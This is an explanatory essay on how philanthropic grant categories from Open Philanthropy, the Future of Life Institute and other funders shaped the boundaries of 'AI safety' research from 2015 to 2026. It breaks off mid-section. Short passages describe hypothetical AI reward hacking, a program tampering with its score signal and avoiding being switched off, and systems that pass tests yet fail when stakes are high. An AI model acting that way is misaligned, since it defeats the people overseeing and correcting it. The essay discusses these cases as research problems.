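# How Philanthropic Grant Categories Shaped What Counts as AI Safety Research

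## Who the funders are and how a grant category can define a field

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People disagree about which harms the term covers. One explanation for its current boundaries is that a handful of philanthropic funders set them through their grant categories.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which pay $80,000 a year, support "AI existential safety research". Under the fellowship's rules, this includes developing interpretability methods, which are ways of reading what a neural network is doing from its internal workings, to tell whether a future AI system could cause a catastrophe. Stopping software that predicts which offenders will reoffend from discriminating by race would also reduce harm from AI, but that work does not qualify unless the applicant makes it part of a coherent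 plan to reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. The institute says it considers such work valuable but "outside the scope of this fellowship".

Those rules use "AI safety" in the narrow sense of work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. In the broad sense, the term covers any harm from AI, including biased software. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers worldwide harm up to and including extinction. AI ethics usually means research on fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and power in AI systems already in use, so it deals mostly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and injury to users.

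Most of the funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement a little over fifteen years old whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes longtermism, a view common in the movement, as the belief that welfare in the long-term future should count for far more in such decisions than it does now. A longtermist has reason to treat a small chance of extinction as more important than a large present harm, because extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed. Not all effective altruists agree. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose books helped found the movement, has expressed reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty.

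### Before 2015

The funders built on an existing field, which Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces to two small organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at any mental task. In 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of such AI, after its staff realised that it might do great harm or even kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also around 2005. The university closed it in April 2024 after 19 years, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk's favored transhumanist institute* (2024).

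An older name for the goal in this circle was "friendly AI". Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, still used it in 2011 when he explained why he would not recommend a grant to MIRI. Taillandier and colleagues recount that he agreed unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that MIRI had shown it could do much about it. By January 2015, Elon Musk could use "AI safety" without explanation when he announced a $10 million gift for research.

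MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the early influential articles, and researchers still use terms they popularized, such as "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match human ones) and "corrigibility" (a system's openness to correction). So at least part of the narrow meaning predates the large grants. It does not predate philanthropic funding, though, because MIRI relied on gifts from a small group of private donors, the investor Peter Thiel chief among them.

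### The funders

Existential-risk funders are grantmakers whose AI giving aims mainly to reduce existential or global catastrophic risk. The table lists the main ones. Most of its 2025 figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest in which many numbers are best guesses. The figure for the Future of Life Institute comes from audited accounts in the institute's *Finances* and covers its grants on every subject, not only AI.

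| Funder | Began | Source of money | Giving in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | AI work from 2015 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | about $400 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | Wealthy donors whom it advises | about $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype | about $35 million |
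| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Musk at first; the programmer Vitalik Buterin is now by far the largest donor | $26.7 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 | Many donors | about $3 million |

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to Campos and Schiff, it had put $330 million into reducing extreme risks from AI by 2023. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and reported that Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion through it across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

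The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, and many organisations and researchers got their first funding from it, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The fund is now closing, and the Transformative AI Fund is taking over much of its scope. Longview is also closing one of its funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

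The five funders are less independent of one another than they appear. Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has sat on the Future of Life Institute's board since the institute was founded. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the institute's first grants and gave Longview early support. Yet the funders disagree sharply about strategy. Open Philanthropy once granted $30 million to OpenAI, while the Future of Life Institute requires its fellows to promise to give half their pay to charity if they join OpenAI or a similar company within two years of finishing. Opinion also varies within Open Philanthropy, which wrote in a 2024 reading list that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

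### The split from AI ethics

Campos and Schiff treat the funders and their grantees as a single sector, made up of everyone who tries to reduce extreme risks from AI through private philanthropy. They describe a close-knit culture that first drew transhumanists, who look forward to a "post-human" future, and then the "rationalists" who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruists gained influence from the early 2010s. Unlike the climate and animal welfare movements, this one developed among researchers and wealthy donors, who framed the problem as a technical one. That framing leaves the general public little to do, since it makes progress depend on advanced computer science.

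Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a separate community with roots in engineering and computing ethics. The two communities share many worries, including privacy, manipulation, misinformation and lost jobs, but disagree about priorities. Some people in AI ethics regard talk of extinction as overblown, even pseudoscientific, and as a distraction from bias and privacy. Some people in AI safety reply that a catastrophe would be far worse than those problems. Disputes over attention and funding then deepened the division. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, prominent ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted the same way two years earlier, after Google pushed out their colleague Timnit Gebru over a paper on large language models. Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that the sector built strong ties with AI companies but largely failed to build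 any with AI ethics. They also concede that dividing people into two camps misdescribes many of them.

This history suggests that grant categories alone do not explain the boundary. The dispute is about what matters most, and the people at MIRI held the narrow view years before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. But Campos and Schiff also write that it is hard to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Perhaps the founders supplied the idea and the funders made it the default. A general history of the sector is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

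### From focus area to award

A grant usually starts from a focus area, a standing category with its own stated purpose. Open Philanthropy chose its focus areas by three tests: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do about it) and tractability (how far money can help). The neglectedness test can exclude worthy work by design, because a funder using it tends to pass over problems that others already fund.

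Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* stated that the purpose was to support technical research on accidents and policy work to prepare society for major advances, because the harm could plausibly reach the level of a global catastrophe. This purpose was based on the idea of "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy's website listed the focus area alongside biosecurity under global catastrophic risks, while health and poverty had a separate division.

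That classification still left the funder free to fund work on AI's other effects. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how advances in AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The offer came under the heading of global health and wellbeing, so a researcher could win the money without the work counting as AI safety.

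Within a focus area, the funder may issue a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on stated topics under stated rules. Some rules are eligibility criteria, which a proposal must meet to be considered, while others only state preferences. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, included both in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research. It listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and marked with a dagger those for which it would set a high bar. It also expected to fund some work outside these areas.

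Applicants to that call first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks and invited promising applicants to submit a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. A small grant might then need only a short video call, while a larger one might need further discussion. The funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal and paid only after the legal checks were complete.

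A project can fit a grant category and still be rejected at review. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six eligible subject areas, along with the criteria reviewers used to judge each proposal. These included its theory of change (the applicant's account of how the work would achieve its goal), its cost-effectiveness and the applicant's track record.

Much of the money is not awarded through calls for proposals. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, in which evaluators rank projects and donors decide how much to trust each evaluator. Practical limits also affect which grants are considered. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund recalls adjusting which grants he would consider to fit how the fund's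 host charity operated, because some of the grants he liked best carried legal or reputational risk. A gap in the grant record may therefore be unrelated to how anyone defines safety.

### How a category could shape a field

The simplest way a grant category can shape a field is by paying for work that would otherwise not happen. How much a grant changes depends on what the recipient, and everyone else, would have done without it. If ten other teams are already working on the problem, the grant may change very little. Other funders' categories can also keep researchers out of the field. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he avoided AI safety because "I would stop getting funding" and could not support as many students.

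Researchers can also respond to a call by describing their existing work differently. The Future of Life Institute's exception for work with a "coherent plan" leaves some room for that. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving reported seeing many researchers "switch into safety research", which might mean that they started new projects, relabeled existing ones, or did some of both.

Funders also signal what is respectable. The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants for its first grants, worth about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The sum was modest for a whole field, but the winners included the presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, so a young researcher could reasonably conclude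 that the subject was no longer fringe.

Grants for training shape a field more slowly. Funders have paid for online courses, research forums, fellowships and programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. Campos and Schiff point out that early grantmakers had to choose people when the subject had no degrees, credentials or record of success to guide them. Those choices helped determine who taught later entrants, and therefore what those entrants learned to call safety.

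Kumar presented the 2015 grants as the start of a "new branch of research". Open Philanthropy called the same programme an important step for a nascent field, and a decade later Coefficient Giving claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Because these funders were describing their own success, their statements are better evidence of their ambitions than of their effect.

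Naming may matter more in AI than elsewhere, though. Effective altruists also tried to redefine "neglected" tropical diseases. Specialists had coined that label to distinguish those diseases from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, but a researcher in the movement grouped them all together, arguing that all were underfunded. The specialists had their own definition to defend, and the World Health Organization has its own list. In AI, by contrast, Karnofsky concluded in 2016 that "there simply is no mainstream academic or other field" with the relevant expertise. If he was right, few people were in a position to object to a funder's definition.

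The last route is imitation. A government or company setting up its own safety programme may borrow a definition already in use. Campos and Schiff see the influence of concepts from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, but they do not trace how the concepts got there.

The claim that grant categories drew the field's boundary comes down to four questions, and the answers need not agree.

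1. Did the texts exclude? Work on present harms might have been ineligible, merely less favoured, or welcome under another heading.
2. Did money follow the texts? A funder can write a broad call and choose narrowly, or make exceptions to a narrow one.
3. Did researchers follow the money? They may have changed their subject, changed only their vocabulary, or been doing the same work already.
4. Did other institutions copy the line? A government with a similar definition may have taken it from the funders, from the researchers they paid, or from its own worries about security.

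## The first definitions, from the 2015 call to the 2020 governance priorities

The first large grant programme defined eligible research broadly. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions to compete for about $6 million, the first part of Musk's $10 million gift. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) allowed "any project that focuses on making AI more robust and/or beneficial", even if its topic was not on the institute's list, but excluded work that aimed only to make AI more capable.

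In the 2015 call, "robust" meant that AI systems reliably do what people want, and "beneficial" meant good for society. A project needed to be only one of the two, so economists and lawyers could qualify. The sample topics included labour market forecasting, which does not make any AI system more reliable, as well as labour policy, legal liability for autonomous systems, a possible ban on some autonomous weapons, and privacy as AI gets better at interpreting surveillance video, phone calls and shopping habits. The computer science topics were security, human control, verification (proving that a system has the properties its designers specified) and validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not still cause harm). Discrimination by algorithms was not on the list, though a proposal about it could have qualified as robust or beneficial.

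Very roughly, the institute expected to spend 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education and outreach. Out of $6 million, law, ethics and economics together would get about $900,000. Most grants would be worth $100,000 to $500,000. The institute also offered up to $1.5 million to set up a research centre, but only for AI policy.

Applicants could find more questions in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which had circulated since early 2015 as the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Its short-term priorities included unemployment, privacy, weapons and the possibility that automation would widen economic gaps along lines of race, class and gender. Its long-term priorities concerned AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. The three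 argued that some research was justified now even if such AI was unlikely, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire.

### Two limits on a broad rule

Among eligible projects, the institute gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial even if AI became far more capable. Applicants could meet this preference by studying advanced AI directly or by working on a current problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. A privacy project with no bearing on advanced AI was still eligible, but at a disadvantage.

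The institute also wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US military's research agency DARPA or a company's research budget, and vice versa. This criterion is close to Open Philanthropy's neglectedness test. It probably counted against ordinary research on some of the listed topics, since the NSF might support a conventional study of wages or data privacy.

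Researchers also could not get funding by relabelling their existing work. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) included a question from an imaginary applicant who wanted to repackage a mainstream research programme. The institute called this "fishing for money" and said it would not fund such proposals. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it was more worried about the problem than it had been at the start.

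Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to the programme. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls it the first formal request for proposals in the field and welcomes the range of winning projects, which included work on AI's economic effects and on autonomous weapons. But Open Philanthropy did not adopt the institute's definition unchanged. In a 2015 report on the cause, it described the agenda as "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". It was concerned about loss of control over advanced AI and about the use of AI for war or social control. The second concern had received less analysis, but Open Philanthropy thought it might be just as important. It had not looked closely at unemployment.

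### An agenda about accidents

In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a much more specific agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, limited themselves to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They described five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example:

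- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn which stray objects are rubbish without asking a person about each one.
- Safe exploration: it should try out mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

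*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed possible solutions and experiments for each problem. Olah (2016) wrote in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper therefore mostly avoids superintelligence. Amodei et al. thought that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios.

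"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but discusses accident risk instead. Near the end, it lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety" and says that research on these topics has both urgency and great promise. It therefore treats fairness as part of safety in the broad sense. But it also remarks that people often call accident risk "AI safety", and its own title uses the label in that narrower sense.

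Whether a harm counts as an accident depends on how it arises, not on when it happens or how bad it is. Some of the paper's examples were ordinary even in 2016, such as a classifier that is confidently wrong about a medical diagnosis, or a speech recogniser that fails on accented speech. If software wrongly rates defendants of one race as dangerous because of poor training data, that would seem to be an accident too. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that many of the related topics overlap with accidents, but they did not explain how they separated the two. A reader could have counted bias as an accident without changing the definition.

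### The authors and the funder

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, four of whom were advising Open Philanthropy. In a short post of the same name, Karnofsky (2016) called the four "friends and technical advisors" and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. The month before, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) had named three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism.

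The fourth was presumably Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy disclosed in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the page for its $30 million grant to OpenAI, that Christiano and Amodei were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Fortune (2025) reported on the same ties when Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the AI company that the Amodeis help lead. Later connections between Open Philanthropy's staff and its grantees are harder for outsiders to trace, because staff disclose them internally under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

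The same people had been involved in the 2015 call. Christiano held one of its grants. Amodei sat on the review panel while advising Open Philanthropy, which recounted that he argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Daniel Dewey, who had written the research priorities with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, helped run the competition and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. Because of this overlap, similarities between the two funders' definitions do not reflect independent agreement.

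This does not show that the funder dictated the paper. Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky and Dewey for comments, but the only research grant they acknowledged was Christiano's from the Future of Life Institute. Ideas also seem to have passed from researchers to the funder. Open Philanthropy's 2015 report had already listed research areas that Amodei and Steinhardt recommended, including how systems could learn people's values, detect when they are likely to be wrong, and cope with a change of context. The last two are close to what the paper calls distributional shift. Researchers were therefore supplying much of the category's technical content before Open Philanthropy had much of a programme, and Open Philanthropy could add money and a public endorsement.

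### The case for a narrow focus

Karnofsky had set out the reasons for the programme that spring. His starting point was transformative AI, and his detailed definition of it was wider than the phrase might suggest. As Karnofsky explained, any of three things would qualify:

1. AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that transforms the world.
2. AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at a similar cost to employing people.
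3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology advanced enough to drive a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by itself.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He was fairly confident of that figure and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that the forecast was "very contentious".

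In the essay that made the case for the focus area, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016, Karnofsky gave priority to two kinds of risk. Misuse meant that authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power might use transformative AI, or technologies developed with it, to do enormous damage. Accidents meant that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers did not foresee. He wrote of these risks that "they do not apply to today's AI systems". He also thought that the systems of the day posed few risks of any kind and did significant good. (Open Philanthropy has since cautioned that its writings from before 2023 do not reflect the latest developments in AI.)

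Lost jobs and greater inequality came third. Karnofsky was "tentatively less likely" to work on them, for three reasons:

- They would probably develop gradually, which would give people time to respond.
- The potential damage was less extreme and less likely to amount to a global catastrophe.
- They were somewhat less neglected.

He added that "this could easily change" as Open Philanthropy learned more and found other opportunities. He did not discuss discrimination by existing software or argue for leaving it out. His three reasons do not directly cover it, and the first fits poorly because a harm that is already happening leaves no time to prepare.

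The positive argument used the three tests described earlier. On importance, Karnofsky was looking for low-probability, high-impact opportunities, and he multiplied the size of the stakes by the chance that they were real, so a 10% chance would cut them to a tenth. The best outcomes Open Philanthropy had considered in US policy were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He judged that the stakes of a change like the Industrial Revolution, which could go very well or very badly, would still be far larger after that discount. He could think of no other development as likely to be as transformative in the same period. The argument does not require catastrophe to be probable, and he thought a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take measures to prevent one.

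On neglectedness, many companies and universities were funding AI research, but almost nobody was funding work on these risks. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget was about $1 million, according to the 2015 report. Musk, the main donor behind the 2015 call, had moved on to OpenAI. The call had drawn requests for nearly $100 million, so many researchers wanted funding.

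Karnofsky's main doubt had long been tractability, because transformative AI might be a century away and research done in 2016 might be useless by the time it arrived. He changed his mind for two reasons. If there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the methods of 2016 might still be relevant in the scenario that mattered most. His advisers had also shown him problems that researchers could start on immediately. In one example, a program learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable program acting in the real world might instead learn to tamper with the signal that reports the score and to avoid being switched off. It might discover this strategy only after becoming sophisticated, so it could pass every test and still fail once the stakes were high.

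The case for a narrow focus is strongest for sudden catastrophes. Society can usually learn from gradual harms, because victims complain, journalists investigate and governments respond, even if badly. After a sudden catastrophe, it might not get a second chance. Preparing for one takes years of work before there is any damage to point to, and companies and government agencies have little reason to pay for that, whereas a foundation can wait. Karnofsky argued that even if all the early research turned out to be useless, the money would have produced more people with the right training to work on whatever the problem turned out to be.

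He worried about an "echo chamber" made up of his closest advisers and the effective altruism community, and about encouraging premature regulation. As a check, Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine learning researchers it did not know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the subject. The conversations were a reasonable test of whether AI researchers found the risks credible, but a poor test of whether other harms from AI deserved the money more, since nobody who studies those harms for a living seems to have been on the list.

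Karnofsky's argument was also about where additional funding should go. Someone could accept all of it and still think that biased software is a safety problem that a different funder should address.

### From a preference to a condition

The Future of Life Institute adopted a similar argument in its second call, in December 2017. The institute wrote in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that the field had grown considerably since the first round, but that many of the new groups and funders were concentrating on immediate or fairly short-term issues. It therefore restricted the round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks or learn to do so. Proposals had to address AGI directly or clearly explain why the work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards safe and beneficial AGI.

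In 2015, proposals relevant to far more capable AI had received priority. The new call made that relevance an eligibility requirement. A study of privacy or wages could still qualify, but making AI more beneficial was no longer enough. The expected share for computer science and closely related technical fields rose from about 50% to about 70%, leaving around 30% for economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach.

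The institute's reason was neglectedness, a test that can narrow a funder's category as others start funding the same work. On this account, the institute was responding to a broadening field rather than narrowing it.

The third class of risk was also becoming less visible at Open Philanthropy. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, divided the risks into two kinds, with no separate heading for jobs and inequality. Strategic risks depend on how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI, while misalignment risks depend on whether AI systems reliably do what people want.

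### Judging work by its effect, whatever its motive

In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had joined Open Philanthropy, explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* how the organization chose grants in AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. The main test was whether the work might improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI, especially by reducing the risk of catastrophe. Muehlhauser expected much of the work he funded to concern "more immediate, tractable issues". Researchers' own motives did not matter, and some grantees might have no interest in transformative AI at all.

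Under this test, a specialist in auditing today's software could receive a grant without claiming to worry about extinction, as long as Open Philanthropy thought the methods would be useful later. But the test also left the decision entirely to the funder, since even an applicant who knew the present problem well depended on Open Philanthropy's forecast about a different one.

Muehlhauser's model of success came from nuclear policy. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke up in 1991. Its report helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to introduce a law under which the United States helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy calls its approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for an occasional success on that scale.

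Failure is tolerable in this approach as long as it means that nothing happens. Muehlhauser was more worried about what he called "sign uncertainty", where the funder cannot tell whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. In a footnote he compared two imaginary grants of $1 million each:

| | No effect | 100 units of harm | 100 units of benefit | Expected value | Cost per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
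| Grant that can only fail | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that can also do harm | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |

A grant's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the first grant that is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40. For the second it is (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20. Both grants have a 40% chance of a large success, and the second is twice as likely to help as to hurt, but its expected value is only half that of the first. If its chance of harm also rose to 40%, its expected value would be zero. Open Philanthropy set a minimum for the benefit it hoped to get per dollar, so halving a grant's expected value could rule it out.

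Muehlhauser rightly described this as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It matters for the field's boundary because the uncertainty affects some kinds of work more than others. He wrote that stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He had met this difficulty more often in governance than in technical alignment research. The calculation therefore tends to favour technical work over policy, and studying or training over campaigning for a particular law. Most of the governance grants he described went to research, advice and the training of specialists, though he also supported advocacy when he had become convinced that its goal was good.

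The result also depends on what the units measure. A law that requires employers to check their hiring software for discrimination might have fairly predictable benefits for job applicants, while its effect on transformative AI several decades later could be good, bad or nil. A funder who counts the benefits to applicants faces little sign uncertainty, but one who counts only the effect on transformative AI faces a great deal, and may turn down the grant without doubting that the law would help people.

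### What narrowed and what stayed open

| Text | Work it favoured | Nearer-term issues such as jobs and privacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Making AI more robust or beneficial, with priority for work that would hold for far more capable AI | Eligible in their own right, but with lower priority |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Reducing misuse and accidents involving transformative AI | Lower priority for jobs and inequality, open to revision |
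| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Preventing accidents in machine learning systems | Related problems in safety, outside the paper's scope |
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Safe and beneficial AGI | Eligible only as a necessary step towards that goal |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Governance work likely to improve the outcome of transformative AI | Fundable if they served that purpose |

Reading this table from top to bottom exaggerates the change, because it compares one funder's opening position with another's later one. The Future of Life Institute narrowed its rule between its two calls. Open Philanthropy's position changed much less. It was already concentrating on the highest stakes in 2016, and even in 2015 it was less interested in the kind of policy research the institute supported. Open Philanthropy later judged that it would probably not have funded the first round's six policy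 and strategy projects itself.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for the focus area became more specific. Karnofsky had written in 2016 about global catastrophic risks. In 2020 Muehlhauser described the focus area as part of a portfolio that Open Philanthropy had chosen for longtermist reasons, and noted that even a large nuclear war might not matter much from that point of view. This moved the target from catastrophes in general towards those with permanent consequences.

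Open Philanthropy's category remained wider than the institute's in one respect. A surveillance system could be transformative without being anything like AGI, so surveillance research could fit Open Philanthropy's definition directly. Under the institute's 2017 rule, it would have needed a link to AGI. Both funders continued to accept work on current systems as a means to later goals.

The label narrowed along with the institute's rule. The 2015 competition was called the "International Grants Competition", and the institute added "AI Safety" to the title in the round that required relevance to AGI. Earlier in 2017, Open Philanthropy had explained "AI safety" as "work toward reducing potential risks from advanced AI". Neither funder invented this narrow meaning, but a researcher who learned the term from either funder's grant pages in 2017 would have learned it in that sense.

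## Eligibility tests in the calls of 2021 to 2026

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on alignment in deep learning systems, AI systems built from large neural networks. It defined alignment as the problem of creating systems "more capable than their designers" that robustly try to do what the designers intended. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Asya Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (posted as abergal, 2021) listed four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and "truthful and honest AI". The winning projects received $16.6 million in all, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.

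A study of biased hiring software does not fit that definition of alignment, because the software is not more capable than its designers. Research on chatbots that state falsehoods fit more obviously, under the fourth direction. In a draft of Open Philanthropy's call, Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead wrote that researchers who understood their background views on the risks would do the work more fruitfully. Applicants could ignore that advice, but the later calls set conditions they had to meet.

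### Governance and the link to catastrophe

Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026. It had asked for work in six areas:

- Technical AI governance, such as model evaluations, security standards and compute governance, which means monitoring or controlling the computing power that AI needs.
- Policy development, or working out government policies in enough detail for policymakers to debate them.
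- Frontier company policy, meaning practices for the companies that build the most advanced models, such as incident reporting and third-party audits.
- International AI governance, including cooperation between the most important states.
- Law, including liability and antitrust.
- Strategic analysis and threat modelling, including forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive.

Judging by the headings alone, a researcher on present harms could have applied under several of them, for example to study audits of hiring software or lawsuits by people whom a chatbot has injured. But the call also listed two kinds of ineligible work: governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", and proposals better suited to another of the funder's open AI calls.

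Coefficient Giving would consider exceptional proposals outside the six areas if they were relevant to catastrophic risk. At review, a project also needed a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from transformative AI less likely or less severe.

How hard the test was to pass depends on what counts as a catastrophe. While it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving gave three examples in a footnote to the call:

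1. Misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity or drives it extinct.
2. AI helps someone develop extremely powerful biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or develops them by itself.
3. Technology advances so fast that it disrupts global institutions, the balance of power or other aspects of society, with effects that may be irreversible.

The third example is broad enough that an economist who expects AI to put most people out of work within a few years could probably argue that their research qualifies. Someone who studies how landlords use tenant-screening software would find that much harder, even if the software wrongly rejects many tenants.

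A proposal for stricter rules on such software also faced Open Philanthropy's doubts about some kinds of regulation. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), explain that the funder wanted regulation to be proportionate to the risks and often found proposals aimed at smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive". It was typically sceptical of any regulation that it did not expect to reduce the worst risks. So it sometimes doubted that work on regulating smaller harms was good at all, rather than seeing it as good work that someone else should pay for. The same essay supports regulation of the largest risks.

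The funder did not require applicants to share its opinions, and it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its AI staff. But it warned that familiarity with the perspective behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, and it provided a reading list that included *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A specialist in discrimination law could read everything on the list in a few weeks, but would still be at a disadvantage to someone who had spent years in the field.

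The relevance test also affected access to other donors' money. With an applicant's permission, Open Philanthropy staff could pass a proposal to more than 20 other philanthropists, who it expected would together give more than $50 million in the area in 2024. These donors acted on only a minority of its recommendations and had other advisers, but a proposal that failed the test lost the chance to reach all of them through a single form.

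Open Philanthropy also rejected some proposals for reasons unrelated to their relevance. In October 2024 it raised its bar because it was receiving more applications than its staff could handle, and it acknowledged that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. It usually preferred initial grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects first try other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving eventually closed the call so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. It expected to give more to AI governance in 2026, so a growing share of the money may now go to work that no published eligibility rule describes.

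### The 2025 technical call

The technical call was larger and much more detailed. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation.

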